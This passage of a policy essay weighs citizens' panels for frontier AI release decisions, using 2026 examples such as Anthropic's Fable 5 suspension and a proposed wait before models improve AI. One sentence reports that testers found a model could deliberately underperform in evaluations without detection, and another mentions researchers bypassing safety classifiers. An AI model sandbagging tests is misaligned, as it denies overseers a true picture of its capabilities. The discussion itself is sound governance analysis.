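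OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which summarises how the company follows the Code, lists a narrower set of sources. For information from outside its model tests, it lists external research and data, literature reviews, market analyses, and internal and external experts, but not forecasting or any participatory method. To identify risks, OpenAI may also use feedback from academics, industry bodies and governments. The framework doesn't present these lists as complete, and OpenAI has run public exercises on its Model Spec, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI would refuse to consult the public about systemic risk. But the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

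OpenAI reviews this framework at least once a year. Its legal staff consider incidents and changes in law, model capabilities and industry practice. OpenAI could add a panel's report to that list without changing the schedule. The framework already allows for fast releases by letting OpenAI skip updating its report on an existing model if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month.

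### California's law and Anthropic's reports

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must disclose how much third-party evaluators helped assess those risks. The law has no similar rule for members of the public, but a company may include them in its framework.

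A large developer that does not comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to answer a panel in writing would therefore risk a penalty as well as its reputation if it broke the promise. It could withdraw the promise by changing the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives a cautious company a reason not to make the promise at all.

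A panel could instead examine one of Anthropic's Risk Reports each year. The reports appear every three to six months, so with a release every six weeks, each would cover two to four new models. The panel could concentrate on the section on whether the models' benefits justify their risks. In each report, Anthropic also reviews some earlier decisions and any safety goals it failed to meet, so the panel could see how well past reasoning held up.

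A trained citizen panel could read the public version of a report and meet twice within the 30 days that Anthropic allows its external reviewers, but it couldn't replace those specialists. Anthropic also usually seeks feedback from other outside experts before executives approve a report. It would have to create a separate role for citizens, preferably at that stage.

If Anthropic added such a role to its policy, an existing review could help enforce it. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could check whether Anthropic had convened the panel and answered it on time, but not whether the answers were good, because the review excludes "substantive outcomes".

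### The proposed 60-to-90-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would slow the use of AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still release the model to the public in the meantime.

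Anthropic promised to try a shorter version itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that only six more generations remain before people lose control of AI. Six waits would then gain 84 days, which he thinks is a poor substitute for stopping.

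The forecaster Eli Lifland is more favourable but also wants longer waits. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are median results from a model of AI progress with very uncertain assumptions, and the longer wait's effect depends on companies applying it to every improvement, however small.

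Neither writer considers using the wait for public deliberation, but 60 days would be just long enough for a panel that organisers had already recruited. Members could read a briefing for two weeks and deliberate for a month, leaving the company about two weeks to answer. If members had as long to read the briefing as ECAST participants do, Anthropic's 14 days would run out as they finished it. A standing panel could meet within the 14 days if its question was narrow.

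Because the wait would not delay a public release, the panel would consider whether and under what conditions the company should use the model in its own research. That decision may be more important than the one about public release, and the public has less influence over it. Customers can protest when a company changes a product, as GPT-4o's users did, but they may never learn how the company uses a model internally. A panel could also advise the agency on whether to extend a particular wait.

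Amodei's outline would also require companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so the evaluators can judge whether safety practices are adequate. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. One of them could be a social scientist who brings a panel's questions to the release review, although the proposal doesn't include this.

The outline would also let the government block a model's release or internal use through a "well-defined administrative process". Lifland supports that power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. If he is right, officials will need a defensible way to make those calls, and a panel's published criteria could form part of it. An ordinary public comment period would work less well, because it mostly attracts companies and campaign groups.

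The EU's code, SB 53, Anthropic's policy and Amodei's outline all allow for a citizens' panel, but none requires a company to convene one, answer its recommendations or delay a release until the panel has reported.

Companies might adopt panels voluntarily if doing so gave them an advantage, as Amodei says has happened with other safety practices. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Guston's account of anticipatory governance lacked this kind of incentive. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, and a practice that attracts AI researchers, such as strong safety testing, may have little in common with one that gives outsiders a say in the researchers' work.

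## What participatory assessment cannot supply

A company that gave outsiders a say in its releases would still need specialists to find out what its models can do. Security rules would keep some of the evidence from ordinary citizens, and their advice would not bind the company, its rivals or the government. A citizens' panel can still be useful within these limits, but its supporters sometimes claim too much for it.

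### Measuring a risk and judging it

Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a weapon by giving the same tasks to two groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary search tools. Specialists then mark the work without knowing which group produced it. Lay people can't do this because they would struggle to tell a dangerous answer from one that is plausible but wrong.

Voting on the question would not help. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members, but only if each of them is right more often than not. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time when each person has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time when each has a 40 percent chance. A model that hides its abilities during tests can make each person more likely to be wrong than right. OpenAI's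 testers found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, so a panel that read its answers would probably be misled, however long it deliberated.

Specialists make mistakes too, but other specialists can catch them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic model's search for flaws in widely used software. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

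Lay people are better placed to judge how much of a measured risk is worth accepting. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example. Its classifiers block requests for help with hacking and, as a safety margin, many requests that are probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around these safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

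Testers can measure how many harmful and harmless requests a filter blocks, and a panel could help decide how many blocked harmless requests to accept for each harmful one stopped. Suppose users send a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. A loose setting blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones, while a strict setting blocks 99 percent and 5 percent. The strict setting would stop another 40 harmful requests and block another 40,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each additional harmful request it stops.

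A panel would need experts to explain what those 40 requests could do. Most members would probably accept the inconvenience if one of the requests might shut down a hospital. They might not if all 40 only saved attackers a few minutes of searching, especially since some of the blocked users would be trying to repair their own systems.

The objection to this division of labour is that experts also make value judgements when they measure. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Testers can score each of these, but whether a minor jailbreak that anyone can find should count as worse than a severe one that few could discover depends partly on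 whom the company most wants to protect.

The objection is right, and it means panel members could also discuss which harms to measure, how to weigh them, and how certain a company must be before it treats a model as safe. Specialists should still determine what the results are.

### What an open panel could not have heard

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much of the evidence can be secret. On April 7, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on Firefox flaws, it produced working attacks 181 times, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

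On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had at first considered such a model too dangerous to release.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

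A panel meeting in public would have lacked important facts at each stage:

| Question for the panel | Missing fact | Reason | What the panel could have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get Mythos Preview first? (April) | Where the flaws were | Attackers could use them | How many flaws there were, how serious they were and how few had patches |
| Should Fable 5 stay available? (June) | How to get around its safeguards | Others could copy the method | What weaker models did with the same task |
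| Was the suspension justified? (June) | What worried the government | The order did not explain it | Anthropic's account only |
| Which models should the government review? (since August) | The threshold for review | Officials have classified the test and not published the rules | General categories of ability, if officials agreed |

In June, even the company lacked some of the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic later concluded that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. This is a strong argument against the suspension, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it, and the government had not published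 its own assessment.

Some of this secrecy is temporary. Carlini and colleagues withheld most details because over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch, but promised to publish them within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a "hash" of each report, a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text would change the code, so readers can later check that the company has not altered the report, though not that the report is correct or complete.

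By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 software projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12 percent. A panel meeting in the autumn could therefore examine some of the evidence behind an April decision and revise the rule for the next release, but it would be too late to affect the first.

Much of the information a panel needs is safe to publish. To advise on who should get a hacking tool first, members need to know that patches take months and that small hospitals have few security staff, but not which line of code contains a flaw.

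De Mooy (2026) similarly argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that government secrecy should protect specific technical findings about AI models but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The US government took a comparable approach to encryption for decades, publishing the strength that triggered export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews take and what it decides.

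The US government has been much less open than that. It finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unreleased in mid-October. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Publishing those criteria would probably not help an attacker.

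Some questions depend on secret evidence, and courts already let lay people hear it. In the United States, a federal grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens meets in secret to decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Jurors at trials that involve classified information do not need a security clearance, and a 1980 law lets the judge replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

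An AI company could adopt a similar rule, with an independent specialist who has full access confirming that the summary given to the panel left out nothing likely to change the panel's view. A confidential panel could depend on the company as a grand jury depends on the prosecutor, who chooses most of the evidence it hears. The public would also have to trust a conclusion based on evidence it cannot see, which companies already ask it to do. Confidential panels therefore make most sense for narrow questions, and when the votes and as many of the reasons as possible are made public.

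### Advice and authority

A company can ignore a panel's advice, and in 2026 the US government also began to override companies' own decisions. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order says nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

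Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to suspend Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Critics describe the result as regulation without published rules. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that officials shape the industry through case-by-case interventions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If a panel had advised Anthropic to keep Fable 5 available, the order would have overridden that advice, just as it overrode the company.

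Companies and governments could give panels more authority in several ways:

| Form of authority | What the panel gains | Who would have to grant it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory input | A hearing | The company | The company can ignore it without saying so |
| Duty to respond | Written reasons for each acceptance or rejection | The company or a legislature | A polite refusal is enough to comply |
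| Power to delay | A fixed pause before release | The company's board or a legislature | A rival may release a similar model first |
| Legislation | A chance to shape rules for every developer | A legislature | It is slow, and politicians may weaken the proposals |

A duty to respond, like the one in German-speaking Belgium, places little burden on a company and lets outsiders see what happened to the advice, but it cannot force anyone to act on it. In France, a citizens' convention of 150 members drew up proposals on climate, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". His government rejected some and weakened others, and the members later gave the government low marks. Because the convention had published its proposals, anyone could compare them with the eventual law.

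A power to delay would give a panel more influence without letting it stop a release permanently. De Mooy's proposal for government reviews could be adapted for this purpose. She would cap the length of each review, after which the company could release the model by default. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to identify their legal authority and give reasons. A panel with a similar power could give a regulator time to examine a problem, while officials who answer to elected politicians would make any longer-term decision.

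AI companies disagree about whether even a government evaluator should be able to stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan that OpenAI published in June. It would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, before release. The centre could not block a model, and the company could go ahead if testing was not finished by a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail safety tests. OpenAI would be unlikely to let citizens block a release when its plan does not let government specialists do so.

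Giving a panel more authority over one company would not solve the problem of competition. Suppose panels at two rival companies each recommend waiting 30 days so that hospitals can prepare. If each company is willing to wait as long as the other does, they need only a credible promise and a way to check it. But if each could win customers by releasing while the other waits, both have a reason to break the promise, and only a rule with a penalty is likely to hold. A panel can recommend waiting on condition that rivals do the same, but it can't penalise a company that releases early.

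Both companies acknowledge the need for common rules. OpenAI argues in its plan, which Khan reproduces, that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A panel on how fast companies should proceed would therefore be more useful to a legislature than to a single firm.

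Lay advice can lead to a change in the law, as it did in Ireland. In 2017, a citizens' assembly there recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered its report, and voters removed the ban from the constitution in a 2018 referendum. The assembly had no power to change the law, but it advised a parliament that could start the process.

### Whose public?

The suspension of Fable 5 affected people in many countries who had no vote in the United States. A panel of Americans would also have left them unrepresented, but it is not obvious how to choose a better one.

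Each way of choosing a panel produces a different "public", and statistics cannot determine which is fairest. If organisers filled 100 seats in proportion to the world's population, about 35 members would come from India and China and four from the United States. If they allocated seats by number of customers, Americans would have many more, and countries where the company does not sell its products would have none. If they chose members according to who might be harmed, they would have to include people who never use AI, since a cyberattack on a hospital would affect them too.

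A worldwide panel is possible. In 2021, the organisers of the Global Assembly used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 people to deliberate on the climate crisis before that year's UN conference. But governments at the conference had no duty to respond to the panel. An AI company could promise a response more easily than nearly 200 governments could. Translation and briefing in many languages would still make a panel take longer.

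A panel's size also limits how precisely its votes can measure opinion in the wider population. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give an answer and n is the number of people. If 71 of 100 people vote for a proposal, the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 80 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

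Even that calculation overstates how much a panel's vote shows about public opinion, because panel members influence one another, so their votes are not independent, and most of the public hasn't heard the same evidence. The vote shows what one group concluded after learning about the subject. Organisers could better judge how dependable that conclusion is by running two or three separate panels on the same question, since agreement between them would be harder to attribute to one persuasive speaker.

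Unlike participatory assessment, a large survey can measure national opinion precisely. Anthropic's Public Record survey had a national margin of error of 0.6 points, though the margin for Wyoming was 9.1 points. Its national results describe only Americans, and only their views before any deliberation.

These objections matter less if the panel's job is to find reasons the company has missed than if it claims to speak for everyone. A member who explains that a rural clinic has nobody to install an update has made a useful point, regardless of how many other people would have thought of it. Company executives, who make the decision now, don't represent the public either. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts.

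### The case against democratising AI

Some critics would object to wider participation even if organisers solved these practical problems. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He argues that wider participation doesn't meet a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that it has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

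The objection about legitimacy is weaker because a frontier model can expose people other than the company and its customers to risks they have not accepted. The state, too, needs a justification when it switches off a product for everyone who uses it.

In the United States, Congress had passed no law on frontier releases by early December 2026, so a company panel would duplicate very little federal work. If Congress created a regulator that consulted the public well, a separate panel at each company might become unnecessary.

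Paying participants and selecting them at random can make it less unfair to ask for their time, but it can't remove their blind spots. The ordinary people who imagined AI's effects on the news overlooked its environmental harm, and a panel of today's adults may give too little weight to future generations. Expert evidence would help with problems that specialists already recognise.

Himmelreich's last objection is the most serious for a panel that a company runs. If the underlying problem is that a few firms have too much power, inviting 100 people to advise one of them does not change that. Respondents to Anthropic's survey also seemed to want accountability. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent put legal liability for companies among their top three answers, more than chose any other option. Himmelreich proposes making the public bodies that carry out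 collective decisions more democratic. A panel that advised a regulator could contribute to that, so his argument applies mainly to panels that answer only to companies.

Defenders of participation dispute much of the sceptics' case. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They also note that people disagree about both what "democratising AI" means and whether it is desirable.

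*Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, sharing its profits and governing it. It warns that wider use may not always be desirable, because someone could use an AI tool to discover new toxins for chemical weapons. A public with more control over Mythos might have chosen to let fewer people use it. Opening a model to everyone therefore doesn't necessarily make a company's decisions more democratic.

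In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues accuse technology companies of using the language of democracy without considering how people could govern AI collectively. They criticize companies for calling a product democratic because many people can buy it. A company might use a citizens' panel to make the same kind of claim.

### Participation-washing

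Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that gives a company legitimacy but gives the people consulted no power over the result. The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned about it in machine learning in 2020. They distinguished three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data; consultation; and justice, in which people have a lasting share of power. A company could call any of these participation, even though people who label data may have no say in what it builds.

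Older frameworks rank exercises by how much power they give participants. Groves and colleagues describe Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which has manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Arnstein regarded one-way communication as little more than tokenism. A later version, from the International Association for Public Participation, rises from "inform" through "consult", "involve" and "collaborate" to "empower". Most of the AI companies' exercises so far belong under "consult". OpenAI has gone further in its language, arguing that letting people influence the rules of systems like ChatGPT could help "avoid undue concentration of power". But influence over a chatbot's answers can't prevent that concentration if the company keeps control of everything else.

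Asking a panel only narrow questions can have the same effect as ignoring its answers. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan, which has "democratic governance" in its title, defines safety as protection against the most catastrophic risks. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job loss. This focus is defensible, but a panel confined to it could not discuss job loss, the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. Khan also warns that a body which keeps revising its own standards is open to influence by whoever knows most about the technology. A panel that relied on company staff for all its briefings would be open to the same influence.

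Outsiders can look for several signs that a panel has real influence:

- The company names the decision, and its date, before the panel starts, and members may recommend against release.
- The company writes down what it plans to do before it hears from the panel and publishes a hash of that document. When it later releases the text, outsiders can see whether the plan changed.
- An independent organiser chooses the participants and witnesses, and can publish the report without the company's approval.
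- The company answers every recommendation by a set deadline and gives reasons for those it rejects.
- At least some of the advice it follows costs it money, time or customers.
- Former members can check what the company did and publicly correct any misleading account of their views.

Organisers should look at these signs together, because a company can easily imitate one of them. For instance, a company that accepts 19 of 20 recommendations can advertise a 95 percent acceptance rate, even if the one it rejected was to delay the release. A change between the sealed plan and the final decision would not prove that the panel caused it either, since a new test result or a rival's launch could also have caused it. The company's written reasons would help outsiders tell these causes apart.

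Refusing all weak forms of participation would also mean losing some useful changes. A 2023 exercise gave participants no binding power, but it led Anthropic to add a principle on disability rights. A modest consultation does little harm if the company doesn't overstate it. It becomes dangerous when the company uses it to argue that the public has approved a release, or that regulation is unnecessary.

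Independent organisers have some leverage because a company that wants credibility needs them to run its panel. They can insist on separate funding and a broader question, as ECAST did over the Harvard geoengineering experiment.
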